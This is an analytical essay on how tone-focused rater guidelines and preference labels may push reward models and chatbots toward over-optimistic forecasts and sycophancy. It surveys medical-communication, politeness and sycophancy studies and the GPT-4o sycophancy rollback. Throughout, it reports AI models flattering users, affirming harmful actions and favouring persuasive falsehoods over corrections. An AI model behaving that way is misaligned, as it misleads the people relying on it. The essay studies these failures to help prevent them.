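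The median score was 15 after the more optimistic message and 23 after the less optimistic one. 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the other and 21 had no preference. The more optimistic message also improved ratings of qualities that have little to do with warmth. After it, 63 patients rated the doctor trustworthy, compared with 39 after the less optimistic message, and 73 rated him able, compared with 50. If raters respond the same way, good news could make a reply seem more reliable as well as kinder.

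The order of the videos affected scores about as much as the message did. Patients gave better (lower) scores to whichever doctor they saw second, with a median of 14 against 23 for the first. This doesn't explain the main result, because half the patients saw the optimistic video first and half saw it second. The trial's primary comparison also used only the first video each patient saw, before any order effect could arise. The optimistic doctor's median in that comparison was 19, against 26 for the other doctor. For the second video alone, the medians were 10 and 17, the same seven-point lead for the optimistic doctor.

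It is harder to say whether the optimistic message was inaccurate. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that treatment may be possible if she gets stronger, even when she probably won't. The optimistic doctor gave no probability, and the researchers didn't ask patients what they thought her chances were. But the less optimistic doctor had told her plainly where she stood, and vague hope could easily leave her with a rosier view than her condition justified. Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2017) themselves describe a doctor with the more optimistic message as "inappropriately optimistic" in their report on a follow-up trial, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*. The first trial therefore shows that people find a doctor kinder when he gives more hope in the same manner, but not that they would prefer a false number to a true one.

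In the follow-up, 128 patients with advanced cancer watched a video and then read that the patient in it had done badly. Their ratings of the doctor's compassion hardly changed, whichever message he had given, but they became less willing to choose the optimistic doctor for themselves or their families. Raters don't get this kind of correction, because nobody tells them whether an agent accepted the manuscript.

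Hope and kindness overlap partly by definition. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* (Hughes, Vennik and colleagues, 2022) reports that the CARE measure, the questionnaire patients most often use to rate a clinician's empathy, counts communicating positivity and hope as part of empathy. A patient who marks down a discouraging doctor is therefore using the questionnaire as its designers intended. If a company's guideline defines "supportive" in a similar way, a rater could prefer the 50% reply without misunderstanding the instruction.

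Most of the differences between cancer patients and paid raters suggest that the effect is weaker in raters. The patients were watching a conversation they might soon have themselves, or had already had, while a rater reads about a stranger's manuscript and has no personal stake in the estimate. The patients judged a person's face and voice. A rater judges text, often with the rival reply beside it, which makes a gap between 50% and 10% easy to notice. Raters are also usually told to consider accuracy, which the patients were not asked about.

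Some rating instructions, though, encourage raters to put themselves in the writer's place. Hosking and colleagues told the people who scored overall quality to imagine they had sent the request themselves and to consider how happy they would be with each reply. OpenAI's advice for borderline cases, to ask which reply one would rather receive, encourages this too. Raters who do this may also start to share the writer's hopes. The writer presumably hopes to hear 50%, so any tendency among raters to favour replies that agree with the user would add to the effect.

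### Tact and stated probabilities

People also expect kindness to change the content of bad news, and they adjust for it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" soon suffer from insomnia and, separately, from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, yet people thought the doctor had a higher probability in mind for deafness, which they considered worse news. The probabilities they chose as the best fit for the doctor's meaning averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

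The difference came from why people thought the doctor said "possibly". For deafness, 60% thought he was being tactful rather than unsure, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who thought he was being tactful about deafness put its probability at 74%, while those who thought he was unsure put it at 55%. Among the 295 people who thought he was unsure about both conditions, the difference disappeared (57% for insomnia, 56% for deafness). So listeners who expect tact adjust for it by assuming that the truth is worse than what they are told.

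Speakers do soften probabilities this way. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, told 132 American online workers that a friend's second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, and asked them to pass this on using one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". A second scenario concerned the chance that a friend's shares would fall. The workers then chose the motive that best described their answer.

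| Motive the worker gave | Understated the risk to the car | Understated the risk to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| To communicate the probability | 14% | 6% |
| To be tactful | 51% | 27% |
| To be cautious in case of error | 42% | 47% |

Understating a risk is over-optimistic content in the strict sense, and these workers linked it to tact without being asked to be tactful. They named their motive only after choosing a phrase, so some may have been excusing a poor choice. Earlier experiments by Juanchich and Sirota (2013), reported in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, avoided that problem by telling some participants to be tactful and others to be informative before they chose their words. The tactful group communicated a lower probability of the bad outcome.

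That experiment resembles a tone instruction more closely than the other politeness experiments here, because an instruction about manner changed the probability that people conveyed. The researchers worried that participants had guessed the experiment's purpose and tried to comply. This objection matters less for a rater guideline than for a theory of politeness, because a rater who guesses what the company wants and complies would produce the same biased labels. A larger limitation is that raters choose between phrases rather than produce them. A tactful person may soften their own forecast and still recognise a false one in somebody else's reply.

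The findings about listeners suggest one reason a rater might miss the error. A rater who regards a softened forecast as ordinary good manners, and assumes any sensible writer will see through it, may not count 50% as wrong. Sirota and Juanchich report that in earlier studies, listeners who expected tact adjusted numbers as well as words. But to get from 50% back to 10%, the writer would have to know that the chatbot had raised the number out of tact, and by how much.

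### What raters check

In the error-marking task, Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid 60 pence for each pair of replies, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time a worker had to read the request and both replies and check each reply for at least seven kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, workers scored 0.94 on whether a reply refused a reasonable request, which anyone can see at a glance, and 0.64 on factual errors.

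To find out what people rely on when they don't check thoroughly, the researchers changed the style of the replies. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and other replies had no style instruction. The researchers then marked a sample of 300 replies carefully themselves, as a standard for judging the crowdworkers. Leaving out refusals, the shares of replies marked as containing a factual error were:

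| Style of reply | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The assertive replies contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. The cautious replies contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' marking is an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing and each style made up only part of the sample. Still, only a very large bias on their part could produce a reversal of this size.

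More assertive replies also got higher overall scores from a separate group of raters, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether people liked replies because they were assertive or thought replies sounded assertive because they were good. Replies with more complex language also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.53.

A reply can be assertive without being warm or optimistic, as in "Agents will reject this manuscript." The experiment therefore isn't direct evidence about encouraging replies, but it does show that a style can hide errors from people whose job is to find them, and warmth might do the same. The style instructions also changed how positive the replies sounded, as measured by a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and this change may have contributed to the result.

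Asking raters about a quality made it count for more in their overall scores. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark errors in each reply and also give it an overall score, then compared these scores with those from people who had never seen the list of errors. Almost every type of error was more strongly linked to the overall score among the raters who had just looked for it. A company that asks its raters about encouragement just before they choose a reply may therefore give encouragement extra weight, even without stating in the guideline how important it is. The same effect could help accuracy if the questions were about facts.

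Raters also seem to dislike expressions of doubt more than they like expressions of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain". Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty.

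Raters' dislike of hedged replies may be partly reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues had nine chatbots answer exam questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, and those that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A rater who marks down a hedged reply may thus be picking up a real sign of error. That justification doesn't apply to a reward model trained on the four datasets, because the researchers gave it only the opening of a reply to a question about a capital city, such as "I think it's", with no answer that could be wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86.

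By itself, raters' dislike of doubt leads to overconfidence rather than over-optimism, because they prefer "No agent will take this" to "Agents may not take this" as much as they prefer "You will find an agent" to "You may find an agent". An instruction to reward encouragement could upset that balance by giving raters a reason to reject the blunt bad news, while they might still prefer unhedged good news. These studies did not test how a dislike of doubt and a tone instruction work together.

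### When people keep kindness and accuracy apart

Hopeful framing can be accurate. If the 10% figure applied to each submission and agents decided independently, a writer who approached seven agents would have a 52% chance of at least one acceptance. Agents presumably agree to some extent about what is good, so the real figure would be lower. A reply that explained this would be more encouraging than a bare 10% and just as true. In medicine, a hopeful forecast can even help bring about the outcome it predicts. Hughes and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials that linked clinicians' optimism to better physical symptoms and quality of life, although much of that evidence concerns pain. A literary agent's decision, though, doesn't depend on what a chatbot told the writer.

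Many people also say they dislike false hope. For *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, Lyness, Vennik and colleagues (2021) interviewed 33 British patients who had watched or read two consultations about arthritis, one empathic and optimistic and the other neutral. The patients accepted optimism only if it was realistic, fitted the individual patient and came from a doctor who had listened. Many were wary of it for illnesses such as cancer, where they thought it could seem insincere. Some of the 20 clinicians Hughes and colleagues interviewed worried that optimism can sound patronising and uncaring to a patient in distress. A rater with that reaction would find the 50% reply less supportive.

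However, what people say in an interview may differ from how they rate. Before showing the videos, Tanco and colleagues asked their patients whether they preferred optimistic or realistic information, and found no significant difference. Patients still found the doctor more compassionate when the message was more hopeful, and their stated preferences didn't predict their compassion ratings. Interviews about arthritis and a trial with cancer patients aren't directly comparable, but a company that asks its raters whether they value honesty will probably learn little about which reply they will choose.

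A reply can also show kindness in ways that don't change the facts. In *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, 1,025 emergency patients reported which of 27 behaviours their doctor had shown. Careful listening had the strongest association with perceived compassion. *Giving Honest Information to Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintains Hope* found that patients kept their hope when told the truth about their prognosis, even when it was bad. A reply could apply both findings by responding closely to what the writer has said about the book and then giving the 10% figure.

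Tact doesn't always distort the message either. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* (2023), speakers who had to break bad news signaled that an unwelcome answer was coming but didn't hedge explicitly. A second group rated the messages, and the softening hadn't changed what they understood. This conflicts with the studies in which tactful speakers understated a risk, possibly because participants in those studies had to choose from a list of probability phrases and could express tact only by changing the probability. Raters choosing between a warm 50% and a warm 10% are in a similar position, since the tone is equal and they can reward extra support only through the number.

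Training may help raters avoid mistaking good news for kindness. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters would partly reduce the confusion between criteria, but they didn't test this. Experience could also help, since someone who has read hundreds of replies calling a manuscript promising may stop taking the word as kindness.

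## What sycophancy studies show about human preferences

If raters mistake good news for kindness, the labels that companies have already collected should show some bias toward good news. Researchers have mostly searched those labels for a related fault, sycophancy, which means telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sycophancy often produces over-optimism, because most people hope for good news. But a sycophantic reply to a writer who is convinced that their manuscript is worthless may be too pessimistic.

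### Four behaviours under one name

Studies of sycophancy measure several behaviours, and a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

| Behaviour | What the chatbot might do | What would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a stated belief | Agree with a writer who says that agents accept most manuscripts | The actual acceptance rate |
| Praise beyond merit | Call a dull first chapter gripping | The verdict of independent readers |
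| Emotional validation | Tell the writer that anyone would be nervous while waiting | Usually nothing, because it makes no claim about the book |
| Over-optimistic forecast | Put a 10% chance at 50% | The results of many similar submissions |

A forecast can be over-optimistic without being sycophantic. A chatbot that gives every writer a 50% chance of acceptance, including those who expect rejection, isn't adjusting its answer to anyone's beliefs. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to detect such an adjustment. A model estimates the same probability with no opinion mentioned, with a belief about the answer attributed to a third party, and with that belief attributed to the user. An estimate that rises from 10% to 30% only in the third case suggests sycophancy.

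A model can also do well on one kind of sycophancy and badly on another. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much eight models protected users' self-image and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least. Gemini had been the most sycophantic model in an earlier benchmark, which tested whether models gave up correct answers under pressure. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern.

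### Which replies won in existing labels

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024), which Anthropic first released in 2023, begins with tests of five chatbots. They praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 2 called one explanation of the sun's colour a strong scientific argument when the user said they liked it, and flawed when the user said they didn't. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

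Developers had trained all five chatbots with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its early RLHF work, in which raters largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ counted as +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did and 0 if they were equal. A regression then estimated a weight α for every feature:

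P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Reward models use the same logistic function, so the weights break a reward down into parts people can name. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.24, a reply with more of that feature has a 56% chance of being preferred over a reply that matches it on all the others.

No single feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on the probability that people preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative manner predicted choices better in some checks. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. The model combining all the features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

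The estimate for matching a user's beliefs ranks high partly because it combines two features, one for beliefs the user had stated and one for beliefs the user had implied. However, the regression pulled every weight towards zero unless the data supported a value further from it, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

The features included being empathetic, friendly, polite, optimistic and motivating. Sharma and colleagues plotted the weights instead of listing them, and their chart appears to order the features from those that helped a reply most to those that helped it least. "Empathetic" comes third, just above relevance and truthfulness. "Friendly" and "polite" are well down the list, and "optimistic" is last.

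That is some evidence, though not strong, against a general preference for good news, at least in this dataset. The regression controls for how empathetic, friendly and motivating a reply is, and those features may account for much of what people like about optimistic replies. GPT-4 was also asked only which reply was "more optimistic", so a cheerful recipe and an inflated forecast could both qualify, and probably few of the conversations were about someone's odds.

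The feature for matching beliefs has a similar problem, since it also covered the user's preferences. A vegetarian recipe matches a vegetarian user's preferences, and the rater is right to choose it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta project, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader judged whether each claim a user made was valid, then scored how far each reply agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. In 92% of cases in a test set, the grader matched the majority verdict of three people on whether agreement was inappropriate.

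The researchers applied it to three datasets. In Anthropic's, raters chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who try out models on a public site, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
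|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often occurs where agreement is appropriate. Anthropic's data fit that conclusion fairly well, since the gap was +14.5 for valid factual claims and only +3.4 for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena's data fit it badly, because voters favoured agreement more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid (+14.2).

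A writer's hopes for a manuscript are probably closest to another of the grader's categories, unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and work, where the gaps were +8.6, +7.9 and −1.5. How much people like agreement evidently varies with who they are, what they are rating and how the researchers ask the question, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to tell which matters most.

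### Persuasive falsehoods

Sharma's team also compared truthful replies directly with sycophantic ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for a comment. They paired a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively that the user was right, with either a bare correction or a correction that explained the mistake.

The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may have been a preference for detail, because the bare corrections explained nothing, while each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that included an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply. But on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most plausible, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

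Sharma and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each pair, choosing between the sycophantic reply and the explained correction. The crowdworkers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic reply wasn't flattering them, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore probably reflect a lack of knowledge more than a desire for flattery.

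The experiment can't show whether people favour good news, because the misconceptions were mixed. Some were hopeful, such as the belief that anyone could get into Harvard by studying really hard, and others were gloomy, such as the belief that reading in the dark will make you blind. Most were neither, such as the claim that gold is the heaviest mineral.

The researchers then examined what happens when a reward model selects or trains replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best. It consistently picked more sycophantic replies than the same reward model did when its input included a request for truthful answers. The ordinary reward model still reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, compared with no selection: giving way to a user's wrong answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement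 learning, by contrast, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on their work followed their opinions more closely. Whether training amplifies a preference in the labels therefore depends partly on the method.

Some sycophancy was already present when preference training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this further in three open models with published training stages. They scored each model on three benchmarks just before preference training, when it had learned only from text and example replies, and again just after. In every comparison, the earlier version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the later version's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

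These models were small, and some of their example replies came from larger, preference-trained models, so human preferences may have entered that way. In all three, the preferred replies also activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did, which is consistent with the regression on Anthropic's labels. People can therefore prefer agreement without that preference being the main reason a finished chatbot agrees.

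### Affirming the user

Agreeing with people about facts is only a small part of what pleases them. Cheng and colleagues defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image they want to keep up in front of others. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models they tested offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for human advisers.

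The study used 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets to test whether preference labels reward this. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as suggestions in place of instructions. They were no more likely than rejected replies to accept the user's framing. This suggests that the labels reward a gentle manner more than acceptance of the user's framing. But if models accept the framing nine times out of ten, both replies in most pairs will accept it, and raters will have no real choice on that point.

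In a later project, an overlapping team wrote replies that did differ in substance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts were the same advice requests, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions. The researchers calculated the share of endorsements only among replies that took a clear position.

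Models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. On the advice requests, models were 48 points above the human rate of 39%. They endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful actions, and these three figures average about 49. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the researchers selected posts with an unfavourable verdict, which made the human rate zero.

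Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested how people respond to affirmation. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. Each person read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, 801 people read neutrally worded replies that they believed came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

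Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also had more trust in the affirming model's competence and integrity and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The first experiment varied tone and content independently. The warm style had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on willingness to return, whereas the affirming content raised both. So people's approval seems to have depended on being told they were right, regardless of the reply's tone. If the same holds for estimates of odds, a rater could prefer the 50% reply to the 10% reply even when both are plainly worded, and a company couldn't solve the problem just by asking for a neutral tone.

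These findings carry over only partly to raters. The replies endorsed or condemned someone's conduct, and none stated a probability. There was no neutral reply for comparison, because pilot participants often took neutral replies as approval. And the participants, like the cancer patients in the compassion trial, had a real or imagined personal stake that raters lack.

Each participant also saw only one kind of AI, so the ratings don't show which they would have chosen. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most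 useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective. Users could apparently distinguish feeling understood from getting good advice, and many chose the AI that made them feel understood.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT showed what can happen when a company rewards users' approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. It added that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

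OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

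The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI also didn't measure sycophancy in the tests it used to decide on a release. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

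The testers' remarks show how a problem of content can first appear as a problem of tone. They noticed that the model sounded different, but OpenAI had no measurement that could have shown whether the substance had changed too. It had changed, and OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A measure of optimism alone would have missed some of these changes.

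The episode is indirect evidence about rater guidelines. People who press a thumbs-up button are judging a reply to their own question, with no written criteria and no other reply to compare it with. OpenAI said only that the new signal had probably amplified the shift, and it had changed several other things at the same time. It didn't report whether the model's probabilities had become less accurate. Still, the episode makes it credible that approval from ordinary users, given enough weight in the reward, can push a widely used chatbot towards pleasing people, and that user satisfaction tests won't reveal the problem.

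In August 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5, was too formal, OpenAI announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, users would notice small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery. The company said its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality.

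If that is right, a company can add warmth without adding sycophancy, at least in small amounts. The announcement gave no figures and did not say what the tests measured. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The difference depends on the case. "Great start" is a courtesy when someone asks for help with a packing list, but a writer who pastes in a first chapter will read it as a judgment of the work. A test of whether the model gives in to false claims would not catch that or inflated odds. These details matter because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, other researchers have found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate.

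### What an instruction might add

These preferences appeared without any known instruction to reward an encouraging tone, so they don't show how much such an instruction would add. It could strengthen people's existing leaning towards agreement and affirmation by making it seem legitimate. It could also change little if raters already reward support as much as they are willing to.

An experiment with AI judges gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Bhattacharjee's team had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. One version of each rubric emphasised the value and another its opposite. An AI judge scored replies under each rubric, and the team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores. They counted how often the model agreed with users when it should have challenged them.

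| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Opposite emphasised | 36.9% |

Emphasising a value raised sycophancy by two percentage points compared with a neutral rubric. The difference between opposite rubrics was largest for supportiveness, at six points. The effect had the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

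The researchers had asked Claude for criteria on each value without mentioning sycophancy. Its supportiveness rubric still rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". Its social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Because these rubrics rewarded agreement as well as a pleasant manner, the experiment can't show what an instruction limited to tone would do. It does show that someone trying to define supportiveness can easily write a rule about content instead, and a person drafting a guideline for human raters could make the same mistake.

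## How a reward model learns over-optimism and training enlarges it

A tone instruction can lead a reward model to give higher scores to replies that overstate the odds of a good outcome, even if the raters are indifferent to the odds. Raters may choose replies purely for their warmth, but warm replies often contain good news, so the reward model may learn to reward good news as well. Training can then turn a small error in the reward into a large change in the chatbot's replies.

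### Two routes into the reward

Suppose that a rater's liking for a reply, or its utility, depends on how encouraging it sounds and on how far its claims exceed the evidence:

utility = a × tone + b × optimism

The weight a is the value raters place on encouragement, which a tone instruction is meant to raise. The weight b is the effect of optimism when tone is equal. It is negative if raters notice inflated claims and mark them down, zero if they don't notice or don't mind, and positive if they mistake good news for kindness. Let optimism be 1 for a reply that gives the manuscript a 50% chance and 0 for one that gives it 10%. If these two replies are equally warm, their utilities differ by b. A b of 0.41 would mean that raters choose the inflated reply 60% of the time.

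In the first route, the instruction makes b positive. Raters reward the 50% itself, perhaps because they think a supportive reply should contain good news. Even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score inflated odds higher, so better training can't remove the problem.

On the second route, b is zero, so raters have no preference between two equally warm replies when one gives an estimate of 50% and the other 10%. But the replies they compare are rarely equally warm. If the chatbot tends to add good news when it writes warmly, raters who choose the warmer reply will usually choose the more optimistic one too. Optimism then helps to predict their choices, and a reward model that measures tone poorly will learn to reward it.

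The size of that credit is easiest to derive in an extreme case, where the reward model registers optimism but not tone. Fitting a straight line to the raters' utility gives optimism a weight equal to its covariance with utility (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by its own variance:

weight on optimism = Cov(utility, optimism) / Var(optimism)

Substituting a × tone + b × optimism for utility gives

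weight on optimism = b + a × Cov(tone, optimism) / Var(optimism)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. When optimism is either 0 or 1, the ratio in that term is the average tone of the optimistic replies minus the average tone of the others. If a is 1, b is 0 and the optimistic replies are on average 0.6 units warmer, the reward model gives optimism a weight of 0.6, although the raters gave it none. Attentive raters can offset this error by marking down inflated odds. If b were −0.6, the learned weight would be zero.

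A reward model is more likely to measure tone noisily than to miss it entirely, because language models are good at recognising a warm style. For example, it might count the words "a good chance" as a sign of warmth when they are a claim about the odds. Suppose tone and optimism, each measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.6, and the reward model's measure of tone contains as much noise as signal. The weight on optimism is then about 0.37, compared with zero if the measure of tone were perfect.

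Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) offer the closest published theory in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, and divide a reply's features into those that determine its quality and "spurious" ones that only accompany quality in the training data. A spurious feature can gain weight if chosen replies have more of it on average than rejected ones, or if it correlates with a feature that determines quality. Optimism would meet both conditions on the second route. The theory doesn't cover the first route, because it assumes that raters' preferences don't depend on spurious features.

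In their equation, the two contributions cancel if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the differences in score are small, and the model measures every relevant feature accurately. The second route therefore requires both a poor measure of tone and a correlation between tone and optimism.

Real models can fall well short of that ideal. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, describes training a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data (0.99). The model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. Every relevant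 fact was in the prompt, but few training examples could have taught the model which facts mattered. Warmth and optimism presumably have a correlation lower than 0.99, so the effect on a reward model could be weaker.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern in chatbot data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges rely too much on features such as length, list formatting and flattery, and traces this to differences between the chosen and rejected replies in widely used training data. The problem also occurs outside language. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined how rewards learned from preferences can depend on "distractor" features that merely correlate with the true reward.

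The omitted-variable formula is exact for linear regression but only approximate for a reward model, which fits the Bradley-Terry formula. Moya and colleagues' theory also relies on a linear approximation, which is valid when score differences are small. Variation in tone that the reward model doesn't capture makes raters' choices look more random than they are, so the fitted score differences are smaller. If tone varies by about one unit among equally optimistic replies, the learned weight will still be positive, but closer to 0.45 than 0.6.

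### Why more labels don't help

Collecting more labels reduces random error, but neither route depends on it. On the first route, extra labels make the estimate of the raters' bias more precise. If raters choose the inflated reply 53% of the time, 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the bias might be mistaken for chance. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.16 points, and the reward model can learn the bias reliably.

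On the second route, the error comes from how closely warmth and optimism go together in the chatbot's replies, and extra labels only give a better estimate of that correlation. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that reliance on such correlations depends on the distribution of the training pairs, so more pairs from the same distribution will not remove it. In a supporting experiment, when the researchers reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, a small neural network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, worse than guessing. It did no better after training on 128,000 pairs than after 2,000.

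Changing the set of pairs could help with the second route. If raters saw accurate warm replies as often as inflated ones, optimism would no longer predict their choices. This would not help with the first route, where raters reward optimism even when tone is equal. To fix that, the company has to change what raters reward, for instance by rewriting the guideline.

Hiring more raters doesn't help either if they all share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to share a bias towards replies that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally. This hypothesis is untested. The paper has no data from preference raters, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. But the paper's arithmetic applies to any influence that raters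 have in common.

If an influence affects the raters behind a fraction f of the labels and makes them δ percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, the overall preference for that kind of reply shifts by f × δ. In one of their illustrations, a 15-point shift in 20% of the labels raises the overall preference from 50% to 53%, which again gives the favoured reply a reward lead of about 0.12. A tone instruction could produce the same result with a much smaller effect on each rater, because every rater on the project works under it. If f is close to 1, an average shift of three points is enough.

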